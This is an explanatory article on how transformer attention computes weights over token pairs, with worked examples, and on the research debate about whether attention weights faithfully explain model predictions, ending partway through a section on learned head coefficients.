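# How attention in transformers weights pairs of tokens, and how far those weights can be interpreted

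## How attention turns pairs of tokens into weights and averages

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most large language models are transformers or close relatives. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first transformer, a machine translation model built around an operation called attention. Attention carries information from one token to another and gives every pair of tokens a number, the attention weight. For any one token, the weights are positive and sum to one, and the network uses them to average over the tokens available to that token.

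Anyone with access to a model can extract these weights, and a plot of them looks like a record of which words the model used. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that attention "could yield more interpretable models" and printed examples in which parts of the network seemed to follow the grammar of a sentence. Seven years later, in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) still described it as a matter of debate whether high attention implies a meaningful preference. Much of that debate depends on details of the computation.

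### From tokens to scores

A language model first splits text into tokens. A common word is usually one token, and a rarer string is several. The name "Ralph", for example, may be one token when a space comes before it and otherwise split into "R" and "alph" (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). A learned table maps each token in the vocabulary to a vector, which is a list of numbers. The original transformer used 512 numbers per token, and large models can use tens of thousands.

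This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. The residual stream is a running total. Every layer computes something from it and adds the result back in, so the vector changes as it passes through the network. We write xᵢ for the vector at position i.

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. A head multiplies every xᵢ by three of them:

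qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ,  kᵢ = W_K xᵢ,  vᵢ = W_V xᵢ

These are the token's query, key and value. The names come from databases, where a program matches a query against keys and returns the values stored under them. In attention the match is a matter of degree. The token that is gathering information is the query token, and any token it may gather from is a key token. The head computes an attention score for each such pair:

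sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

Here d is the number of entries in a query or key, 64 in the original model. The dot product qᵢ · kⱼ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large when the vectors point the same way, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposite directions.

Dividing by √d keeps the scores from getting too large. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of q and k were independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d. With d = 64, a typical dot product would then be about 8 in size. The next step exponentiates the scores, so without the division, a token with a score of 8 would get roughly 3,000 times the weight of a token with a score of 0. The researchers suspected that such lopsided weights leave almost no gradient, the signal used in training to adjust the matrices.

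As an invented example, take the text "Maria hurt herself" as three tokens, and let d be 4. Suppose the query for "herself" is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the keys are (1, 1, 1, 1) for "Maria", (1, 1, 0, 0) for "hurt" and (1, −1, 0, 0) for "herself". The dot products are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0.

### From scores to weights, and from weights to an average

During training, a model that writes text from left to right predicts the next token at every position at once. The whole text is present, so without a restriction the model could use the very tokens it is supposed to predict. A causal mask prevents this by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity.

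Softmax then turns the scores into weights. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total over the visible tokens:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(sᵢₗ), summed over all l ≤ i

The scores for "herself" are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the query for "hurt" gives scores of 0 for "Maria" and 1 for "hurt" itself, the head's full attention pattern on this text is the following table, with one row per query token.

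| | "Maria" | "hurt" | "herself" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maria" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "hurt" | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0 |
| "herself" | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The last step is the average. Let the values be (1, 0) for "Maria", (0, 1) for "hurt" and (1, 1) for "herself". The head computes

0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1) ≈ (0.76, 0.33)

A fourth matrix, W_O, maps this short vector to the width of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the vector at "herself", which now contains information from "Maria".

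Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to all three scores would leave the weights unchanged, so a score means little without the others in its row. Larger differences concentrate the weight on the highest-scoring tokens. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0, for example, changes the weights to about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Each weight also depends on the other visible tokens. If the text had one more visible token with a score of 2, the weight on "Maria" would drop from 0.67 to 0.40, even though the query for "herself" and the key for "Maria" had not changed.

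Softmax also never returns exactly zero for a finite score, so the zeros in the table above all come from the mask. A token whose score is 10 below the top one still receives about 1/22,000 of the top token's weight. That is negligible for one token, but 10,000 such tokens would together receive almost half as much weight as the top token. Theorists sometimes study hard attention, an idealised version that puts all the weight on the highest-scoring token or tokens. Softmax approaches hard attention only as the gaps between scores grow.

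### Where a head attends and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues, a team at the AI company Anthropic, rewrote these steps in a form that nobody would use to run a model, because it is slow, but that makes a head much easier to think about. Substituting the definitions of query and key into the score gives

sᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) / √d = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ / √d

The query and key have disappeared as separate objects. What remains is one matrix, W_Qᵀ W_K, placed between two residual-stream vectors. The output can be rearranged too, since W_O is a linear map and can move inside the sum:

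output at i = W_O Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (W_O W_V) xⱼ

A head has two parts that share no matrices. The QK circuit, built from W_Q and W_K, determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, built from W_O and W_V, determines what the head copies from an attended token and writes at the query token. If a key token has the same weight for two query tokens, it contributes the same vector to both.

The score formula is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each of the two vectors when the other stays fixed. Suppose the query token's vector is a + b and the key token's vector is c + e. The score is then exactly the sum of four terms: a with c, a with e, b with c, and b with e. If a stands for "this is a pronoun" and c for "this is a person's name", the a-with-c term measures how much that pairing raised the score. QK attributions, which write a score as a sum of such interactions, rely on this identity.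 The weights have no equally simple breakdown, because softmax exponentiates the score and then divides by a total that involves every other visible token.

The split also isolates the non-linear part of the computation in the simplified models that Elhage and colleagues studied, which have only attention layers and no normalisation. All the non-linearity in these models comes from computing the attention patterns. If we record the patterns from one run and hold them fixed in a second, the second run's output is a linear function of the input tokens.

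Storing behaviour in two separate pieces has a drawback, which Elhage and colleagues found in small models with a single attention layer. A head may learn that when "keep" appears earlier in the text, "mind" is likely to follow "in" and "bay" is likely to follow "at". The QK circuit handles the pairs keep–in and keep–at, and the OV circuit handles keep–mind and keep–bay. Because no part of the head handles all three words together, the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

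### How distance enters the score

The score described so far doesn't depend on the order of the tokens. If "Maria" and "hurt" swap places in the example, the first layer's output at "herself" stays the same. Vaswani and colleagues dealt with this by adding a vector of sines and cosines, different for each position, to each token's starting vector. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) later introduced rotary position encoding, which has become one of the most common methods.

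Rotary encoding leaves the residual stream alone and acts on queries and keys. It divides each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats a pair as a point in the plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. The fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token. The slowest turns by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian, with the usual settings. If Rⁱ stands for all the rotations at position i, the dot product becomes

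(Rⁱ qᵢ) · (Rʲ kⱼ) = qᵢᵀ Rʲ⁻ⁱ kⱼ

Rotating both vectors by the same extra angle does not change the angle between them, so the two positions affect that angle only through the distance j − i, which a head can still learn not to use.

If the query and key in each pair of coordinates are (1, 0) at every position, the fastest-rotating pair contributes the cosine of the distance to the dot product: 1 at distance zero, 0.54 one token back, −0.42 two back and −0.99 three back. The slowest pair still contributes 0.995 at a distance of a thousand tokens. The contribution of fast pairs therefore depends strongly on exact position, while that of slow pairs barely changes with it. If the head's matrices also rotate every query by one radian relative to the keys, the peak in the fastest pair moves from distance zero to distance one, and the head favours the previous token whatever that token is.

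Barbero and colleagues found heads of this sort in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. Two of the sixteen heads in its first layer made unusually heavy use of fast pairs, and the patterns of such heads were almost purely positional. Over the model as a whole, queries and keys were much larger in the slow pairs, which Barbero and colleagues suspect carry information about meaning. They also dispute the common claim that rotary encoding helps because it makes attention fade with distance. Attention does fade this way if all queries and keys are the same constant vector, but they seldom are in practice. For random queries and keys, the expected dot product is zero at every distance, and for any query and any chosen distance, some key makes the weight largest exactly there. Distance alone therefore doesn't explain a low weight on a distant token.

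With rotary encoding, the matrix between the two vectors in the QK circuit is W_Qᵀ Rʲ⁻ⁱ W_K, which differs for each distance. The score is still bilinear at any given distance. But Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) note in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that position influences the score without being present in the residual stream, so a description of the two vectors alone misses it. Some recent models use rotary encoding in only part of the network. According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, three in four layers of the Marin project's base model attend to a window of 2,048 tokens and apply rotary encoding to half of each head, while every fourth layer attends to the whole context without rotary encoding.

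### Many heads and many layers

One head produces one average per token, so a head that attended to both the subject of a sentence and the previous word would return a mixture of the two. Vaswani and colleagues gave each layer eight heads, each with 64-number queries, keys and values, which together take about as much computation as a single full-width head. They described the layer's output as the eight results joined end to end and multiplied by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own slice of that matrix and adding up the eight outputs. Heads in one layer therefore act independently and their outputs add, so a researcher can study or delete one without redefining the rest.

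Heads that are independent in this algebraic sense need not each have a separate function. A head may give a token almost no weight because a neighbouring head already fetches the same information. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, list attention heads among the parts of a network that do not always correspond to single interpretable computations.

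A feed-forward layer, which researchers usually call an MLP, follows each attention layer and transforms the vector at each position independently of the others. A full model repeats this pair of layers many times. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 such pairs.

After the first layer, a weight on a token can refer to information that came from other tokens. In the first layer, the vector at "herself" describes little beyond that token. After the head in the worked example has acted, the vector also contains information from "Maria". Suppose a second-layer head at some later token then puts most of its weight on "herself". The attention pattern shows a link to "herself", but the head may be copying the information that came from "Maria". Elhage and colleagues call such a chain a virtual attention head, because the two heads together move information from "Maria" to the later token, a link that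 appears in neither head's pattern. Earlier heads can also change where a later head attends by altering the vectors from which it forms its queries and keys.

By the middle layers, this mixing has happened many times. Elhage and colleagues avoid calling these vectors "embeddings", partly because they believe the residual stream often reserves some of its space for information about tokens other than the current one. A weight in layer 40 is a weight on a position, and the word at that position is only a first guess at what its vector contains. Tracing everything back by brute force is also impractical, because the number of possible paths through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between start and end.

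### Models without a full table of weights

Comparing every token with every earlier one takes computation that grows with the square of the text's length, and many current models avoid it in most of their layers. Raschka writes in *Hybrid attention* that 36 of the 48 layers in Qwen3-Next, an open model from Alibaba, use linear attention and the other 12 use softmax attention.

Linear attention replaces the list of earlier keys and values with a memory matrix M of fixed size. In the simplest version, as Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, set it out, each token adds one entry and each query reads the whole matrix:

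Mᵢ = Mᵢ₋₁ + vᵢ φ(kᵢ)ᵀ,  output at i = Mᵢ φ(qᵢ)

where φ is a function applied to keys and queries alike. Multiplied out, the output is still a sum of values, each with the coefficient φ(qᵢ) · φ(kⱼ), so something like a weight survives, though it need not sum to one. The versions in current use alter the update. They first look up what the memory already returns for the new key, write only a correction, and let older content decay. What remains of an early token then depends on everything written after it. *DeltaTrace* (2026), a method for assigning credit to input tokens, has to follow a token's contribution backwards through all the intervening memory updates. One can still work out a coefficient for each pair of tokens by multiplying the updates together, but it can be negative, and it changes with every key in between.

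Sparse attention still uses softmax but applies it to fewer tokens. In the design that *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes, a small extra component, the indexer, uses little compute to score all earlier tokens, and the head then computes ordinary attention over only the top-scoring ones. *IndexCache* (2026) gives the usual number as 2,048 and explains that developers first train the indexer to imitate the model's full attention. The weights on the selected tokens can be read as in ordinary attention. All other tokens get a weight of exactly zero because of the indexer's scores, which are computed outside the head's QK circuit.

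Kimi K3.1 Pro combines linear and sparse attention. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released it with open weights in November 2026. Raschka's gallery lists 69 linear and 24 sparse layers, so no layer computes a softmax over the whole text. At the maximum context of about a million tokens, a sparse layer passes one token in 512 to softmax. Other recent models still use the older softmax design in every layer, including a 33-billion-parameter coding model from October 2026 with 52 softmax layers.

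### Features

A residual-stream vector is a long list of numbers, and single entries rarely mean anything to a person. Interpretability researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in a model's activations that represent something people can name, such as "a person's first name" or "text in French". Models appear to represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons, which is called superposition. To undo it, researchers train a small separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's vectors as sums of directions from a large learned dictionary. A penalty in training keeps nearly all the directions inactive for any one token. People or other models then label each direction by looking at the texts that activate it.

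Analyses built on features are approximate. They carry an error term for what the dictionary fails to capture, and the feature labels are human judgements. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a related tool, the transcoder, which imitates a model's feed-forward layers with features. When the best version replaced those layers in an 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on half of a varied set of prompts.

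### Three questions about a weight

Someone looking at an attention weight might want to know which token the head attended to, why it attended there, or what difference the attention made to the output. People easily confuse these three questions, and a plot of weights shows only which token the head attended to.

The weight of 0.67 on "Maria" shows that the head attended mostly to that token, although in later layers a position may hold information from other tokens.

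The QK circuit determines where the head attends. Given features for both tokens, Kamath and colleagues multiply out the score and list the feature pairs that contributed most, along with bias and error terms. This explains the score, but the weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. A token may get a large weight because its own score is high or because something suppressed the others, and Kamath and colleagues say they have no automatic way to find such inhibition.

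Such an explanation is a hypothesis about causes, and one way to test it is steering, in which researchers scale a feature up or down inside the running model and check whether the output changes as predicted. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est* ("the opposite of 'small' is"), which it completes with *grand*. For the heads that carried "small" to the final position, their method pointed to features for "opposite" on the query side. When they turned those features down, the model became much less likely to answer "large" and began to offer words close to "small", such as *peu* and *faible*. Turning down "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect. These results are fairly good evidence that the "opposite" features matter to the answer on this prompt, but little evidence of what the same heads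 do on other text.

The effect of attending to a token depends first on the OV circuit. In the "Maria hurt herself" example, if the value for "Maria" were (0, 0) instead of (1, 0), the weight on "Maria" would still be 0.67, but the output would be about (0.09, 0.33), all of it from the other two tokens. Kamath and colleagues therefore measure a head's part in linking two features by multiplying the attention weight by the OV circuit's effect on those features.

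One can answer this question without knowing why the head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues held attention patterns fixed and traced how the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each had a clear path to the answer, but "National" had hardly any influence. They guess that it mainly affected where heads attended, which their method cannot show because it keeps attention patterns fixed.

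Even a large OV contribution may not matter, since later layers can leave it unused or replace it. Testing this requires ablation, which removes a component to see what changes, or activation patching, which takes a component's output from a run on one prompt and inserts it into a run on another. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) applied both to Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid with three linear layers for every softmax layer. They gave the model a made-up dictionary of eight entries, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. When they cut the network off at successive depths, the answer first emerged at layer 19, a softmax layer that normally put 0.83 of its attention on the requested entry.

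They then disabled the three linear layers just before it, and attention to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06. The model still answered every question correctly because softmax layers further up recovered the answer, but its margin in favour of the right value over an alternative halved, from 23.8 to 11.6 in raw output scores. In a smaller model of the same family, with less of this redundancy, accuracy fell to 0.13.

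Patching showed that those three linear layers matter more than the ablation alone might suggest. Zeng and colleagues took the layers' output at the final position of a prompt about one key and inserted it into a prompt about another key, with the same dictionary. In 99 of 100 pairs, the model then gave the first prompt's answer, and the attention in layer 19 moved to the entry for that answer. Patching any other block of linear layers had no effect.

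Ablation can also mislead in the opposite direction, by exaggerating a layer's role in retrieval. Silencing the network's first three layers reduced accuracy to 0.01, but it also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, from 10.6 to 1,059 on ordinary Wikipedia text, so the model had lost far more than its ability to look things up. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the attention computation in those layers with a linear map applied to each token separately, accuracy returned to 1.00, so the layers' contribution to this task did not require moving information between tokens.

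## A text classifier whose attention weights were replaced: do weights show which words mattered?

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) replaced the attention weights in trained text classifiers with very different ones and found that the predictions often barely changed. The experiment tested a practice that researchers in language processing had followed for years. They shaded the most heavily attended words in printed texts and presented those words as the reason for a model's output.

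Most of these classifiers were recurrent networks, the usual design before transformers took over. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a vector as it goes. The type that Jain and Wallace mainly used, a bidirectional LSTM, makes one pass forwards and one backwards. Each word ends up with a vector hₜ, its hidden state, which can hold information from anywhere in the text. A single attention module scores the hidden states, turns the scores into weights αₜ with softmax, and averages. For a yes-or-no task the output is

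ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜ hₜ)

where θ is a learned vector and σ maps any number to a probability. There is only one list of weights per text, which makes this a simpler test case than a transformer.

One of Jain and Wallace's examples is a film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". The model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and "waste" stood out in the attention plot. They then constructed other weights that gave more attention to words such as "was", and the output was still 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

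### Correlations and counterfactual weights

Jain and Wallace asked whether attention gives faithful explanations, meaning ones that reflect what caused the output. They reasoned that if it does, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested this on seven two-way classification tasks, including film reviews, news topics and hospital discharge summaries, as well as on question answering and natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

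They compared the weights with two measures of importance. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out deletes a word and measures how much the output changes. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of words the same way, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and 0 if agreements and disagreements balance.

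For the recurrent models, the average τ between weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. On IMDb film reviews it was 0.37, which means the two rankings agreed on a little over two thirds of word pairs, compared with half by chance. The average τ between weights and leave-one-out scores was similar, ranging from 0.05 to 0.44.

Agreement was much better, ranging from 0.48 to 0.84, in a simpler model that processes each word separately before averaging. Some of that agreement follows from the formula above. If hₜ depends only on word t and the weights are held fixed, the gradient for word t is αₜ times a factor specific to that word. In the recurrent model, each word influences every hidden state, so its gradient is less closely tied to its own weight. Jain and Wallace suspected this, because the weight belongs to a hidden state that may contain information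 from the whole sentence, while the plot shows it as belonging to a single word.

They acknowledged that a long text has many irrelevant words, and that the arbitrary ranking of these words could lower τ. But that noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was higher on every task except natural language inference.

For each text in the second test, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that put weight on entirely different words. For many texts, the difference came close to that maximum. The clearest exception was hospital summaries of patients with diabetes, where a few telltale words seem to determine the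 prediction and moving weight away from them changed it.

Such weights are easy to find because, in the formula, the weights affect the output only through one number, the weighted average of θ · hₜ. The average IMDb review in this dataset has 179 tokens, so there are 179 weights to adjust and only that one number to preserve. If θ · hₜ is about −4.6 at every position, any weights will give an output of about 0.01.

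### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the replaced weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace instead made up new weights for each text separately, so they had not shown that any model would produce such weights, or how much weights normally vary in training.

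Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed fairer baselines. They first trained the same models with uniform weights, so every word counted equally. This barely hurt performance on two news datasets, and they dropped those datasets from the debate, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They then trained eight copies of a model from different random seeds. For patients without diabetes, the weights already varied a good deal from seed to seed, which makes the large differences that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive.

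In another test, they took the weights from a trained LSTM and imposed them on a simple network that sees each word in isolation. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help a different model. The table gives F1 scores, which measure accuracy from 0 to 1 and account for both false alarms and missed cases.

| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, uniform weights | Simple network, uniform weights | Simple network, its own learned weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
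|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple network performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. The LSTM's weights evidently carry some information about which words matter, and that information is not specific to the LSTM.

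For the last column, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary as a complete model, rewarding it for matching the original model's predictions while keeping its attention weights far from the original's. On the four datasets, adversaries whose weights diverged by 0.41 to 0.51 on average changed the predicted probabilities by only 0.014 to 0.036 and classified about as well as the originals. The existence of these rival models supports Jain and Wallace, though the same divergence changed the predictions more than the text-by-text search had suggested. When Wiegreffe and Pinter transplanted weights from a somewhat more extreme adversary, the weights were poor guides on every dataset but anemia.

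The result may not extend far beyond classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes an attempt to train such adversaries for question answering and natural language inference, but the method failed to produce different weights. Such weights may still exist, but attention seems easiest to manipulate in the tasks that need it least.

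### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Much of the disagreement was about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the same prediction, so if the classifier makes that prediction with either set of weights, neither set explains it. Wiegreffe and Pinter answered that attention provides an explanation, which need not be the only one.

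Wiegreffe and Pinter's answer depends on whether an explanation should be faithful, meaning that it describes how the model reached its output, or only plausible, meaning that people find it convincing. If plausibility is the aim, the existence of other weights that give the same prediction is no objection, and the proper test is to ask people, which Jain and Wallace had not done. If faithfulness is the aim, Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that it is reasonable to require the weights to be unique. When many sets of weights can produce the same prediction, no single set shows how the model reasoned.

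Jain and Wallace conceded that a prediction may have several good explanations, and said that the weights should then highlight all of them. For instance, a review might contain two damning phrases, either of which might be enough for the prediction. But the word "was" has no sentiment of its own, and its hidden state probably holds information from the rest of the review, so the example with "was" is weak evidence that the model had two independent reasons.

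### Gradients, and the missing sign

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) argues that saliency methods are a better tool than attention for explaining predictions. Most people who use attention as an explanation want to know which input words mattered to a prediction, and saliency methods are designed to measure this. These people are usually developers, who need faithfulness more than plausibility. The simplest saliency method, gradient × input, multiplies a word's vector by the gradient of the output with respect to that vector. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one, because a confident model's output can be nearly flat around the real input. Occlusion blanks out a word and measures how much the output changes.

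Saliency methods cover the whole computation from input to output, while an attention weight describes one step in the middle, after information from different words has already mixed. They also take little compute, since a gradient needs only one forward and one backward pass. Bastings and Filippova found it odd that researchers judged attention by its agreement with gradients when they could have used the gradients themselves. They also saw limits to saliency. Removing a word can produce a text unlike any in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. One number per word also explains a deep network only in a narrow sense. They still considered the role of attention inside a model worth studying.

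Attention weights are also limited as a measure of importance because they are never negative. In the classifier's formula, word t contributes αₜ(θ · hₜ). The weight αₜ scales the contribution, but θ · hₜ determines its sign, so a heavily weighted word can count against the prediction.

In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how often the input with the highest attention weight counts against the model's prediction. They removed that input and checked whether the model became less confident, as it should if the input had supported the prediction. The model became more confident in 31% of cases on Yelp reviews, 28% on news articles and 40% on questions about images. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be positive or negative, reduced these figures to 2%, 3% and 6%. In one example, the model classed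 a restaurant review containing both "good service" and "horrible garbage" as negative. Attention weights cannot show that the first phrase counts against this prediction while the second supports it.

### What changes in a transformer

Every layer of a transformer mixes information between positions. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural, given openings such as "the key to the cabinets". They measured each word's importance by replacing it with an "unknown" token. The rank correlation between importance and the attention weights from the position that feeds the classifier was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last.

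Their repair, attention rollout, traces the weights back to the input. It averages the heads in each layer, then mixes the resulting table A half and half with the identity matrix I, to account for what each position keeps of its own vector in the residual stream:

Â = ½A + ½I

Multiplying these matrices together, from the last layer down to the first, gives the share of each input token at each final position. Suppose two successive layers both have the "Maria hurt herself" pattern from the previous section. The halved weights from "herself" are 0.335 to "Maria", 0.12 to "hurt" and 0.545 to itself. Information from "Maria" can reach "herself" by staying at "Maria" in the first layer and moving in the second (0.335 × 1), by passing through "hurt" (0.12 × 0.135), or by moving in the first layer and staying there in the second (0.545 × 0.335). These three products add up to about 0.53. *Measuring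 the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) gives the general form of this sum.

In the last layer of the small model, rollout raised the correlation with importance from 0.29 to 0.71. A variant that treats weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow did about as well. The gain was far smaller in DistilBERT, a pretrained model already adapted to classify sentiment, where the correlation with gradients rose from 0.09 to 0.13.

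Rollout treats each weight as the proportion of information passed on, and it ignores values and feed-forward layers. Abnar and Zuidema tested it only on models without a causal mask. They warn that with a mask, rollout would favour the first tokens, because every later position can attend to them. The first token also tends to attract attention regardless of what it is, which would make the bias worse.

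Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out the difference between attention and other explanations exactly, for a classifier with one attention layer. For a single head, with q the query of the special token that collects information for the classifier and w the vector that turns the head's average into an output, the output is w · Σₜ αₜvₜ. Differentiating with respect to the vector xₜ of some other token gives

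αₜ [ W_Vᵀ w + (w · (vₜ − v̄)) W_Kᵀ q / √d ]

where v̄ is the weighted average of all the values. The first term is the effect of changing what the token contributes while its weight stays the same. The second is the effect of drawing more or less attention to it, which matters only if its value differs from the average. An explanation based on attention keeps the αₜ in front and discards the bracket, along with the sign.

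In one example from Lopardo and colleagues, a model classifies the sentiment of a text containing "questionable" and "popular". Every method they tried highlighted "questionable", but the mean and the maximum of the attention weights both ranked "popular" first. Only gradient × input and LIME showed that "questionable" counted against a positive verdict. LIME repeatedly removes random words and fits a simple linear model to the results. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that methods like these two are more informative than attention weights alone, at least in a model this simple.

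### Tests on language models

The newer evidence is less kind to gradients. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on sentiment, news topics and natural language inference. They kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest, removed the rest, and computed how much of the prediction survived:

(score with kept tokens − score with empty input) / (score with full input − score with empty input)

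They then did the same with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beat, so 50% is chance. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78, and an empty input scores 0.50. The words "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone score 0.72, which preserves 79% of the prediction. They beat 46 of the 50 sets, a win rate of 92%.

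Win rates for attention ranged from 44.0% to 94.9% across the 28 combinations of model and dataset, with four below chance. Gradient explanations were below chance in 14 of the 28, often because they picked out words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. This weakens the view that saliency methods are simply better than attention, although Basu and Chakraborty left out integrated gradients for the larger models because it needed too much memory.

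The figures also depend on how one removes the other tokens and words the prompt, so a single figure for how faithful attention is would mean little. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced the other tokens with tokens from other texts instead of deleting them, the range widened to 38.3–96.3%. On natural language inference, the win rate fell from 86.4% to 42.6% for Llama 3.2 but hardly changed for Qwen 2.5, going from 77.3% to 77.5%. GPT-2's win rate on short film reviews varied between 43.4% and 72.7% across five differently worded prompts.

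An explanation's plausibility did not predict its faithfulness. In three models, Basu and Chakraborty measured the overlap between the words an explanation selected and the words people had marked as the reason for the correct answer. For both attention and gradients, the correlation between this overlap and the win rate was below 0.04 in absolute value. With about 400 examples per model, they could have missed a weak correlation but are unlikely to have missed a strong one.

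Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a related flaw in tests that keep each word with a probability equal to its importance score. A method that gives higher scores keeps more words, so it looks more faithful. Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected number of words. They then tested their own method, which combines a token's attention score, its value and the gradient of the output. It did well when they removed the important words, but when they kept only those words, no method was consistently best.

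Tests of this kind change the input, but Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed the attention itself. They added a constant of up to 2 to the attention score, before softmax, of every function word and punctuation mark, such as "the", "of" and commas. These tokens may help a model carry information across a clause. Adding 2 raised attention to them by 16–24%.

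This did not consistently help. GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA did not use context significantly better at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances but got worse at longer ones, so the net effect was near zero, and the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA got worse. Yet inserting extra commas at clause boundaries harmed predictions less than inserting random words. Dangal and Shakya infer that function words matter because of what the model computes at their positions, and that the amount of attention they receive is mostly a by-product.

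The experiment is too limited to support such a broad conclusion. All the models were small, with at most 3.2 billion parameters, and the results come from two to ten random seeds, with only two for each LLaMA model. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens. More importantly, they applied the same bias to every head in every layer. If only a few heads use function words, this bias could help those heads while disrupting the others.

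They also argue that the rate at which average attention falls with distance does not predict how well a model retrieves facts, but their best comparison suggests that it does. Between 5 and 80 tokens, average attention fell by 82% in OPT-1.3B and 90% in the smaller LLaMA. At 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B, whose attention fell less, scored 84% on retrieval, against 58.5% for LLaMA.

### Learning which heads to count

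Basu and Chakraborty averaged attention over all heads and layers, as many studies do. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, produced the strongest result in favour of attention weights by dropping that average. Their method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient. The importance of a piece of text s is

importance(s) = Σ θₗₕ aₗₕ(s), summed over all layers l and heads h

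where aₗₕ(s) is the attention that head h in layer l pays to s, averaged over the tokens of the model's answer. The coefficients θₗₕ can be negative.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid random halves of the input from the model and recorded how the probability of its original answer changed. They then fitted the coefficients so that the summed importance of the visible parts tracked those changes. Training took 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. The same coefficients then work on new texts without further ablations.

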